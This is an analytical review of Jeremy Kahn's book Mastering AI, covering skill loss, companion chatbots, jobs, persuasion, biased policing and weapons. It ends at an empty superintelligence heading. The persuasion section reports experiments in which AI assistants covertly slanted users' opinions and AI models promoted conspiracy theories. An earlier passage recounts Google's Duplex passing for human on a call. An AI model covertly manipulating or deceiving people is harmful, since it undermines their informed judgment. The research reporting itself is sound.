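# Jeremy Kahn's Mastering AI: its arguments about risk and regulation, and how it was received

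## The book and its central idea

*Mastering AI* (2024), subtitled *A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future*, surveys how artificial intelligence may affect people, their work, their politics and their chances of survival. Simon & Schuster published the book, by the journalist Jeremy Kahn, in the United States on 9 July 2024, nineteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. Kahn thinks AI can do far more good than harm if governments regulate it and people use it to aid human ability, not replace it. He told the podcast Pioneers of AI that almost everything that could go badly wrong in the near term comes from taking the human out of the loop.

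### A reporter's book

According to his Fortune biography, Kahn began his career at the business magazine in New York in 1997 and stayed until 2004. He was later managing editor of The New Republic, reported from New Delhi from 2007 to 2011, and spent eight years at Bloomberg before returning to Fortune in 2019. He has covered AI since 2016 and was still Fortune's AI editor as of November 2026.

The book grew out of Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), a cover story that Fortune ran that January. He recounted how OpenAI nearly dropped the chatbot because early testers did not know what to talk to it about, and he drew on documents that projected a 2022 loss of $544.5 million on revenue of just under $30 million. After the article appeared, people told him he should write a book. The introduction reuses parts of the article, including Kahn's comparison of ChatGPT to the Netscape browser,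 the iPod and the iPhone, products that made an existing technology accessible to everyone. The title of the last chapter, "Lights Out for All of Us", echoes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark about AI's worst case, which the article had also quoted.

For the book, Kahn interviewed Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He also spoke to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, co-founder of Anthropic. According to his publication-day newsletter, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (2024), he also interviewed dozens of startup founders, economists and philosophers, along with writers, artists and executives. Kahn recognizes a drawback of such access, which is that the best-placed sources run the companies under discussion. When Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked him in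 a July 2024 talk for the magazine whether he trusted the industry's leaders, he replied that nobody should, because their companies have profit motives that can diverge from what society wants.

The British edition, from Bedford Square Publishers, followed on 1 August 2024, with a paperback on 27 March 2025. The American paperback came out on 8 July 2025, according to the bookseller Tattered Cover. Kahn wrote an afterword for the paperback. About a year after the book was first published, he told The Minor Consult, a podcast by the dean of Stanford's medical school, that he had not foreseen how quickly Chinese companies would catch up, particularly in models that reason through a problem step by step.

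According to Kahn's outline, the book's thirteen chapters begin with a history of AI, then move from the individual mind to relationships, jobs, companies and the economy. The chapters after the seventh, "Aristotle in Your Pocket", cover art and culture, science and medicine, sustainability, democracy and weapons, and the last discusses the possibility of human extinction.

### What Kahn thinks is new about AI

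ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that engineers train to predict text. Kahn explains the method through GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. A Microsoft supercomputer outside Des Moines, Iowa, with more than ten thousand graphics chips, took thirty-four days to process some 2.5 billion web pages, tens of thousands of books and all of Wikipedia. This produced a statistical map of how words relate to one another. The software could calculate a likely next word for any passage and write whole pages by repeating the step. Computer scientists were surprised that learning to predict words also enabled GPT-3 to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, jobs that had each needed a separate system before.

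However, it did not always do what its users wanted. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn for the cover story that the company was looking for ways to "align" its models so that they would not write malware.

Kahn sees many fears about AI as old ones. People had similar worries about the printing press, television and the internet, and he regards social isolation and distrust of the media as existing trends that AI makes worse. But he names three ways AI differs from most earlier inventions.

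Kahn classes AI with writing, metal smelting and electricity, rather than with the telephone or the car, because it could affect almost every part of society and might help create all later technologies. He also emphasizes how fast it is spreading. In the book he writes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within a month (in the July talk he said two), while Facebook took almost four and a half years. He told Pioneers of AI that electricity spread more slowly, partly because houses had to be rewired. The speed worries him because it leaves people less time to adjust, decide on rules and act before harm occurs.

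Another difference is that AI challenges human intelligence. Machines overtook human muscle long ago, but people had always known animals that were stronger or faster than they were, whereas nothing had been able to outthink them. Earlier software calculated faster than any person but followed steps that people had written. In Kahn's view, AI reaches the core of the intellect: the ability to reason, find new ways of solving problems and express ideas in novel forms. Of the three differences, only this one has no precedent, since electricity also had general uses and fast adoption is a matter of degree.

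Kahn distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches a human being across almost all cognitive tasks, from superintelligence, which he uses to mean AI smarter than all of humanity combined. He treats superintelligence as a remote danger. He has not always kept the two terms distinct. In the cover story he described AGI as a "computer superintelligence", and in chapter 1 he uses "singularity" for the arrival of a system that equals or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

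### Turing's test and the choice between complement and substitute

Kahn calls the Turing test AI's "original sin". His argument starts with a 1948 report in which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by the quality of its output, regardless of the process behind it. By that standard, a computer that beat a person at chess was the more intelligent player, even if it won by brute calculation. In 1950 Turing turned the idea into a game. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, each in a separate room, and receives typed answers labeled X or Y. If the interrogator cannot tell which is which, the computer counts as intelligent. The test does not require honesty, and Turing expected both players to lie when lying would help.

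Philosophers objected to the neglect of process. Wolfe Mays, a contemporary of Turing's at the University of Manchester, thought that a machine's cold logic was the opposite of thinking, which he tied to intuition and consciousness. Decades later John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a Chinese dictionary. Notes in Chinese come through a slot, and the man looks up the symbols and passes the right characters back. Searle thought it absurd to say that he understood Chinese. (In Searle's own version the man has a rulebook for answering questions, which makes the case harder, because the people outside would believe they were having a conversation.)

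Kahn's main complaint is about how the Turing test influenced engineers. Because a machine wins by passing for a person, researchers came to accept deception as a method. Google demonstrated its Duplex assistant in 2018 by having it telephone a restaurant, where the employee who took the booking believed the caller was human. Because the test also sets a machine against a person, researchers learned to aim at equalling people and to measure progress by that standard. They gave language models the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam and reported that the software often outscored the average candidate, results that make it look like a possible replacement for workers.

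Kahn contrasts this with an alternative from the technology writer John Markoff, who suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that designers treat AI as having abilities different from human ones and useful alongside them. Economists draw the same distinction between a complement, which makes a worker more productive, and a substitute, which does the work instead. Kahn's hopes for jobs and wages depend on employers using AI as a complement.

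Kahn traces much of the ambition to Turing, though he allows that some of the contests are marketing, since software that beats people makes headlines. The evidence for Turing's influence is thin. Employers can want to replace workers to save on wages, regardless of his 1950 thought experiment. A test against people also doesn't determine how anyone will use the machine that passes it. A program that passes the bar exam might replace a junior lawyer or help one. Kahn seems to recognise the financial motive, because his remedies include a tax on some firms that automate and lay off workers.

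Kahn's argument about measurement is stronger. In the newsletter, he asks for benchmarks that test people and AI working together. A hospital or law firm that plans to keep its staff needs to know how well they will perform with the software, and it can learn little about that from a score for the software alone.

### Eliza and the limits Weizenbaum wanted

Kahn's other source for the book's central idea is Joseph Weizenbaum, a refugee from Nazi Germany who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. In 1966 he produced Eliza, which Kahn calls the first chatbot. It played a psychoanalyst, a role Weizenbaum chose because an analyst can say very little without seeming stupid. The program compared a user's typed words with a set of rules and picked a scripted reply. When no rule matched, it turned the user's statement into a question or said something like "Go on."

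The trick worked better than Weizenbaum liked. Some users refused to believe that Eliza was not human, and his secretary, after trying it, asked him to leave the room. Computer scientists confided in it too. The tendency to see a chatbot as a person became known as the Eliza effect. Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum on the idea, saw no great problem, because he thought such a program was worth having if patients found it helpful. But Weizenbaum came to think the deception mattered more than the help.

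Weizenbaum argued that understanding between people rests on lived experience, which computers lack, so a computer could produce sympathetic sentences but never feel empathy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that people should not let computers make decisions with irreversible consequences or replace humans in any function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love." This was a moral rule, so it would hold even if a computer did the job as well as a person or better.

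Weizenbaum also warned that officials could hide behind systems too complex for anyone to explain. His colleagues dismissed the book as anti-scientific. Kahn thinks most of its criticisms still stand, and he repeats the central one. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that a chatbot's empathy is "ultimately kind of a fraud" because the software has no life of its own to draw on. But his rule is milder than Weizenbaum's. In the newsletter he asks that AI not displace the central role of human judgement and empathy in policing, military affairs, lending and welfare decisions, so software could still advise.

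A verdict on Eliza may not apply to ChatGPT, because the two work so differently. Eliza followed rules that Weizenbaum wrote by hand. A large language model is a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the units' settings whenever the output is wrong. Kahn credits David Rumelhart, Ronald Williams and Geoffrey Hinton with backpropagation, the method that made this training practical for networks of many layers in the 1980s. It uses calculus to work out how much each setting contributed to an error. No one writes the model's replies in advance or fully knows what it has learned.

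### Can an imitation outthink its model?

Kahn writes in his introduction that AI is excellent at imitating understanding, writing, thought and creativity, but in most cases is incapable of the real thing "and probably always will be." He also writes that humans might soon no longer be "the preeminent intelligence on the planet". These claims seem hard to reconcile, because it would be strange for a machine that mostly imitates thought to surpass human intelligence.

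Both claims can be true if "intelligence" means performance and "understanding" means something internal. Turing's chess computer wins without thinking as its opponent does, and a machine might likewise beat people at most intellectual work while understanding none of it. But this distinction is awkward for Kahn because it measures intelligence by results, which he criticizes Turing for doing. It also doesn't resolve the contradiction about reasoning and creativity, which Kahn lists among the human powers that AI challenges and, a little later, among the things it mostly just imitates.

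Kahn's distinction between a thing and its simulation is persuasive about empathy but much less so about solving problems. In the cover story, Kahn mentions a software executive, Amjad Masad, who asked ChatGPT to debug his code, and it did. The bug was gone regardless of how the program found it, so it makes little sense to call this an imitation of debugging. Comfort from a friend is different because part of its value is that the friend has known grief too.

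Kahn was more careful in the July 2024 talk. When an audience member asked about Searle's Chinese room, he answered that language models are "not simply stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that string likely words together without understanding them. He said the models seem to group concepts internally in ways that somewhat resemble human ones. He did not think they had human-level understanding, "at least at the moment", and called for more research.

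"At the moment" and "probably always" are very different forecasts. If understanding comes in degrees and depends on what forms inside a network, then a permanent limit needs an argument. Kahn takes his from Weizenbaum, who argued that machines have no lived experience. But Weizenbaum also held that words cannot fully carry meaning even between two people, since no two people have lived the same life. If understanding language required shared experience, people would not understand each other either, so shared experience cannot be a requirement. Whether AI can understand language was still hotly debated in May 2025, when Quanta Magazine put the question to the Brown University researcher Ellie Pavlick in *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025).

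Kahn's two claims are compatible if the first is limited to empathy. Machines may come to outperform people at intellectual work and still lack the experience that empathy requires. But this narrower claim changes the argument for using AI to complement people rather than replace them. Kahn writes that people should not be fooled into thinking AI can substitute for them, as though its limits would protect their place. Where AI can do the work, those limits don't protect people, and he needs Weizenbaum's moral reason for keeping them in charge.

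## How AI could weaken skills, relationships and jobs

### Losing the habit of thinking

Keeping people in charge does little good if they can no longer judge AI's work. In *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, his own summary of the book, Kahn calls the damage to human intelligence, both emotional and intellectual, the biggest risk AI poses. In the book's introduction, he makes the slightly weaker claim that it ranks first among the dangers that get too little attention. One reason to rank it above fraud or bioweapons is that it can result from ordinary people using a product that works, without any crime or malfunction. Kahn also regards intellect and emotional skill as central to what makes people human.

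Kahn explained to MIT Sloan Management Review how chatbots could weaken skills. A chatbot gives a fluent, plausible answer, and nothing on the screen prompts the user to ask where the information came from, whereas a Google search returns links that the user has to open. Chatbot users therefore check less and get less practice at checking answers and working through problems. Kahn argues that this matters because the brain adapts, strengthening the pathways people use while the others wither. He gives the example of people who grew up with satellite navigation, who find their way less well than older adults who learned with maps. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links, which weakens his complaint about sources, though links help only readers who open them.

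Kahn worries most about writing, which he thinks nobody can separate from thinking. Someone who gives a chatbot five bullet points and gets back an essay never runs into the holes in the argument that drafting would have exposed. Jeff Bezos banned PowerPoint at Amazon for a similar reason. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because people also reason in conversation, in equations and in code. But drafting does test an argument, and a person who hands over the drafting skips the test. (Kahn told Pioneers of AI that he did not use AI to write the book, though his reason was that he couldn't get it to sound like him.)

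### What the experiments found

Kahn cites as evidence the work of the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, which long predates chatbots. At Utrecht University, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf gave thirty people a computer puzzle about moving colored balls between boxes under a set of rules (*Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*). Half had a version that greyed out the buttons for illegal moves. The others could press any button and got an error message when they broke a rule. Each person played nine rounds, with a ten-minute distraction before the last three.

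The greyed-out buttons did not make people significantly faster. In a test of the rules afterwards, the unaided group scored an average of 7.33 out of 8 and the helped group 6.40. In the last three rounds, the helped group reached an average of 7.73 dead ends and the unaided group 1.47, but the overall difference in dead ends fell just short of statistical significance. Eight months later, seven players from each group came back, and all of them got the version without help. Those who had learned without help took 432 seconds to solve the puzzle for the first time, compared with 778 for the others, and solved a related puzzle almost three times as often.

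Van Nimwegen and colleagues called this a pilot study, and it had only seven people in each group. The difference in solving time is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only on a one-sided test. Kahn also overstates the results when he writes that with such software "we never develop effective problem-solving strategies." The group with on-screen help did learn the puzzle, and after their first success in the second session they did as well as everyone else. A follow-up experiment, *The role of interface style in planning*, again found that on-screen help gave no advantage and that people planned better without it.

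Greyed-out buttons only rule out bad moves, whereas a chatbot can give the whole solution. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints but held back the answers, did 127 percent better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

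Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand, and they did not finish significantly faster. One reason may be that people become less persistent after working with AI help, as they did in experiments with arithmetic and reading comprehension. They may have come to expect immediate answers.

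These experiments are good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. Kahn also claims that people will lose skills they already have, but the evidence for this is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study had no randomized control group, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

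### Trusting the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over contrary evidence, can keep skilled people from using their skills. Kahn's book illustrates it with a study from Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot when it pointed the way out, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Office workers make the same kind of mistake, even with more time to judge a tool's reliability. Shervin Khodabandeh of the Boston Consulting Group told Kahn about an experiment in which the firm's consultants used ChatGPT. They did better at generating ideas, but on problems of business strategy the tool reinforced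 wrong answers.

Kahn spent time with NASA's Jessica Marquez, who studies how astronauts work with automated systems. He says the agency found that people whose only job is to watch a machine soon stop paying attention, and that only introducing faults at random helped. People are also slow to notice when software has failed, and may then panic and make things worse, which Kahn calls automation surprise. To address this, NASA runs simulations until astronauts know how a system works and where it breaks down. Kahn gives no figures for these findings in his interviews, but if they are right, they complicate his central advice that employers keep a human in the loop, because that person may exercise very little judgment.

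Kahn's answer is to leave people real work to do. He suggests that they write the first draft themselves and ask the AI to criticize it, as a senior colleague would. He also proposes drills, such as having salespeople write a pitch without AI once a quarter. The Turkish results support the general idea, since the version that left the work to the students did no measurable harm. But first drafts take time, and Kahn lists them among the tasks a copilot, an AI assistant for professional work, can do. A firm that follows his advice gives up some of the productivity that his forecast for jobs depends on.

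### Companions that ask for nothing

Kahn applies the same reasoning to social skills. A companion chatbot has no needs, rarely disagrees and tolerates abuse, and users can reset it if a conversation goes badly. He fears that people will choose chatbots over friends and spouses, who take more effort, then get out of practice with difficult conversations and end up more isolated. He told Pioneers of AI about Replika, a service that lets users create chatbots with personalities they choose, often romantic ones. When the company switched off erotic role play, some users felt as if a lover had died.

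Kahn concedes that the evidence has a large gap. Most studies had compared having a chatbot with having nothing, and they suggested that a chatbot could comfort people who had no one to talk to. He knew of no controlled study that compared chatbots with human friends, or that followed people who already had friends and added a chatbot. His argument depends on that last group. He is probably right if the chatbot takes time they would have spent having dinner with a friend, but they lose little if it only replaces television.

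Researchers have since filled part of the gap. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But a conversation in an experiment differs from a friendship, and short-term relief doesn't rule out long-term harm. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and socialized less with other people. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

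The courts became involved before the science was settled. Character.AI, a companion service once worth more than $1 billion, was sued over the deaths of minors who used it. Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale will include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

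A lawsuit does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, and the harm these families allege is more sudden than the slow decline Kahn describes. The case better supports his statement on the podcast that governments should assume products like these will harm some children and write rules before there is proof. The attorneys general worried about a danger Kahn mentions only in passing. Assistants need a lot of personal information to be useful, and if the company holding that information goes bankrupt, it can be sold.

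### Why Kahn expects no mass unemployment

At Fortune's July 2024 event, Kahn called the idea of mass unemployment "a complete red herring." He reasons that AI can do some but not all of the tasks in most jobs, so it will need human supervision. Accountants, lawyers, doctors and software developers are also scarce, which is part of why they can charge so much, and many small businesses go without their services. If AI makes professionals more productive, prices should fall and those businesses will start buying these services.

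Kahn also expects AI to open the professions to more people. He said on a podcast by the software company Alation that the United States has too few accountants, and that some states are considering lower certification standards. With an AI copilot, someone with a two-year degree in bookkeeping might do some of the work of auditing public companies. People pushed into retail or hospitality by earlier economic changes could return to the middle class. Kahn admits that some highly paid professionals would earn less, but he expects inequality to fall overall.

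Satyen Sangani, Alation's chief executive, objected that an auditor learns over many years to notice when accounts look wrong. Kahn replied that developers could eventually train copilots on this unspoken expertise and have the software coach newcomers. That would help the bookkeeper less than it seems, because once software has learned to spot what an experienced auditor would, employers may not need the bookkeeper, and until then the bookkeeper is badly placed to catch the software's mistakes. Kahn also wants studies of whether accountants with copilots still catch fraud.

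Whether cheaper services mean more work depends on demand, as an illustration with invented numbers makes clear. Suppose accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns in 1,000 hours and charge $300 for each. AI then raises output per hour by 50 percent, and the price falls in step to $200. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If it is constant, sales grow by a factor of 1.5 raised to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by 1.5, because each hour now produces half as much again, gives the change in hours:

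| Elasticity of demand | Returns sold | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1,837 | 1,225 | +22% |
| 1.0 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1,225 | 816 | −18% |

So Kahn's argument works only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. That is plausible for legal advice, which many small firms want and cannot afford. It is less plausible for tax returns, because lower prices give people little reason to file more of them. Firms might also keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices. The calculation assumes that every return still takes some human time, but once software can do the whole job, extra demand need not create any work for people.

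### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

Two years on, Kahn's prediction that AI would not cause mass unemployment has held so far, but his hopes for newcomers look doubtful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The 19 percent figure measures a gap between groups, not the number of jobs lost, and some of the gap may have causes other than AI.

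The Banque de France found a similar split in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Steady headcount does little to rule out later job losses, because employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak market for young workers explains at least part of the decline.

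None of these studies follows the people Kahn had in mind, such as the bookkeeper who moves up to auditing. A new graduate who cannot find a first job is in a different position. But if AI were opening the professions to people with little experience, it would be surprising for young workers to fall behind. Fewer junior jobs would also worsen the loss of skills, because junior staff learn by doing routine work.

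The strongest challenge to Kahn's forecast comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Kahn's forecast assumed that AI "cannot do all the tasks that constitute most people's work", which is no longer true for a growing share of self-contained projects. The index doesn't measure employment, and most jobs involve more than finishing projects to a written brief. The agent also fell short on more than half the projects, so clients still need people to supervise it and identify the failures, though perhaps fewer people than used to do the projects.

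Kahn hedged his forecast about jobs, writing that mass unemployment would not come "anytime soon" and saying in The MAD Podcast's *An inside look at “Mastering AI”* (2024) that "we might see a lot of disruption". The hedge matters more now than it did in 2024 because his argument depends on what AI cannot do.

### Who gains and who gives the orders

Even if there are plenty of jobs, the gains could go to a few companies. Kahn explains why in an excerpt from the book, published by Fast Company Middle East as *Here’s how AI is changing workers relationship with data*. Most firms will rent the same algorithms and computing power from the same suppliers, so data that nobody else has will set them apart. A company with good data can serve its customers better and so collect more data, and the firm that repeats this cycle fastest will beat the others. Domino's Pizza in Mexico, for example, used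 AI to decide when and how to approach its customers. The return on its Google advertising rose by 700 percent, and the cost of winning a customer fell by 65 percent.

The example shows that data can be valuable, but not that one pizza chain will dominate the market. Rivals can buy the same marketing software and have their own customers, and at some point more data may add little. Kahn's argument is more convincing when a company owns data that others cannot collect, such as the results of Pfizer's decades of drug trials. He expects a similar divide among workers. When AI makes average results easy to achieve, Kahn writes, experts who clearly do better than average "will command a premium." This is in tension with his hope that AI will reduce inequality, since workers in the middle of a profession could lose ground to both newcomers and top experts.

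Kahn also fears that lower-paid workers will lose control over their own work. In a passage read out by the host of Pioneers of AI, he predicts that educated workers will keep their autonomy while service and manual workers become "cyborgs" under a demanding AI manager. "Increasingly human agency will become a luxury item," he writes. He told the host that this had started before chatbots, with scheduling software in shops. In his example, the software calculates that an employee called Mike is fractionally more productive on the night shift and assigns him to it, regardless of the effect on his health. The branch manager who used to draw up the rota has no say. Software that complements Mike's labor has replaced his manager's judgment, but employment figures wouldn't show the change because both men still have jobs.

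## Persuasion, weapons and superintelligence

### Filter bubbles and latent persuasion

In *AI with hidden biases may be subtly shaping what you think*, a Fortune excerpt from the book, Kahn warns that personal AI assistants could wrap each user in "the ultimate filter bubble," where people mostly see what fits their existing views. He thinks this could happen because companies train chatbots to be agreeable. In 2024 the best-known chatbots would challenge a user who endorsed a famous conspiracy theory, but on Israel and Palestine or Columbus Day they tended to reply that the subject was complicated. Elon Musk had promised an "anti-woke" chatbot, and Kahn expected such products to inflame the culture wars.

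Latent persuasion occurs when an AI system's slant shifts a user's opinion without the user noticing. It pulls people toward the software's view, so if millions of people used the same slanted model, their opinions would become more alike. Filter bubbles would instead drive opinions apart, because they confirm what people already believe. Nobody has to intend latent persuasion, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data. Kahn gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors that repeats the falsehood that Black people have a higher pain threshold than white people. In the excerpt, Kahn cites experimental evidence only for latent persuasion.

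That evidence comes from Cornell University. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favor social media for half of these people and criticize it for the rest.

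People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Only 10 percent of the people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing, since posts that people spent four to six minutes on also showed the slant.

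Kahn writes that the assistant "subtly" shifted people's views, but 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested argued for the side the researchers had chosen. The researchers wanted to find out what a strong slant could do. They picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views and surveyed people right after the task. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss a heavy slant, but not how far a commercial chatbot's milder slant would move them or how long the change would last.

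*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by the same group, reports two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. Attitudes shifted again, this time on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, pointed out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day despite everything else voters hear in a campaign.

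### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Kahn also hopes that persuasive chatbots can reduce polarization. At Fortune's July 2024 event, he described a Cornell study in which about an hour's dialogue with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. He said the effect was still there four months later and that the chatbot had done better than people trained to change such beliefs.

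Kahn seems to have meant the experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), but he got several details wrong. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the last follow-up came after two months. Only one of the three authors worked at Cornell. The study had no human persuaders, and its control group talked to the same AI about an unrelated topic. The shorter conversations make the result more impressive than Kahn suggested, but the study does not support his claim that chatbots outdo human experts.

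The researchers suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they were too general to address the evidence that convinced a particular believer. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers gave this evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to change the participant's mind over three rounds of messages. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. About 27 percent of the treatment group dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the controls. Belief had not significantly recovered two months later.

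The analysis behind these figures contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers told *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They again found an average reduction in belief of about 20 percent, still present after two months, so the correction affects the exact numbers more than the conclusion. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) describes newer work in which a chatbot also reduced belief in theories that were only starting to spread.

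But chatbots can spread conspiracy theories too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Kahn's hope and his fear are therefore both realistic, and which comes true depends largely on who instructs the chatbot.

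### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

Kahn told Pioneers of AI that chatbots were much more persuasive than human salespeople. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports something close to this, based on four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

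The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7.

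Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, and they acknowledge that experienced ones might do better than the participants they had. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That drop is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about the assistants Kahn has in mind, which people would consult every day.

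Kahn's emphasis on personalization looks less well placed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that training a model to persuade, or telling it how to, mattered more than tailoring its arguments to the individual. Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. Where these methods worked, they also made the models less accurate. A company or campaign could therefore sway people without knowing much about them, which strengthens Kahn's case for letting outsiders audit chatbots.

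### Biased policing and autonomous weapons

Hidden bias can do more direct harm when police act on it. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Kahn describes programs for finding crime hot spots that reproduced racial bias in their training data. In a made-up example of how this can happen, two neighborhoods each have 100 crimes a month, but police patrol one twice as heavily, so they record 40 crimes there and 20 in the other. Software trained on those records will predict twice as much crime in the first neighborhood. If police keep patrolling it twice as heavily because of that forecast, the next month's records will again show 40 and 20, and the forecast will seem accurate.

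Kahn wants designers to correct for past racism by "specifying equality as a goal alongside predictive accuracy." In the example, treating the neighborhoods equally would also make the software more accurate, since both have the same amount of crime. The problem is harder when crime rates really differ. Equality might mean the same number of patrols per resident, or the same risk that police stop an innocent person, and achieving one could rule out the other. Engineers can build either version, but choosing between them is a political decision.

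Kahn's rule that human judgment should stay central also applies to war. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview*, he called the spread of AI in warfare "truly terrifying." He said technology in use in Ukraine, and some of what happened in Gaza, had brought the world very close to scenarios that human rights campaigners had feared for decades. He wants governments to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. His rule would also leave a nuclear launch to human judgment, though Kahn does not mention nuclear weapons in the newsletter where he sets it out. Weizenbaum's ban on computers making irreversible decisions would cover a nuclear launch too.

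Requiring a person's approval may not achieve much by itself. If people in a smoky corridor will follow a robot they have just seen navigate badly, an officer with a few seconds to approve a target may not question the computer's choice either. Waiting for approval is also riskier for an army than for an employer, because the army could lose to one that doesn't wait. A government may therefore refuse the rule unless its rivals accept it. Kahn expects AI to worsen tensions between the United States and China, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

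### The argument about superintelligence

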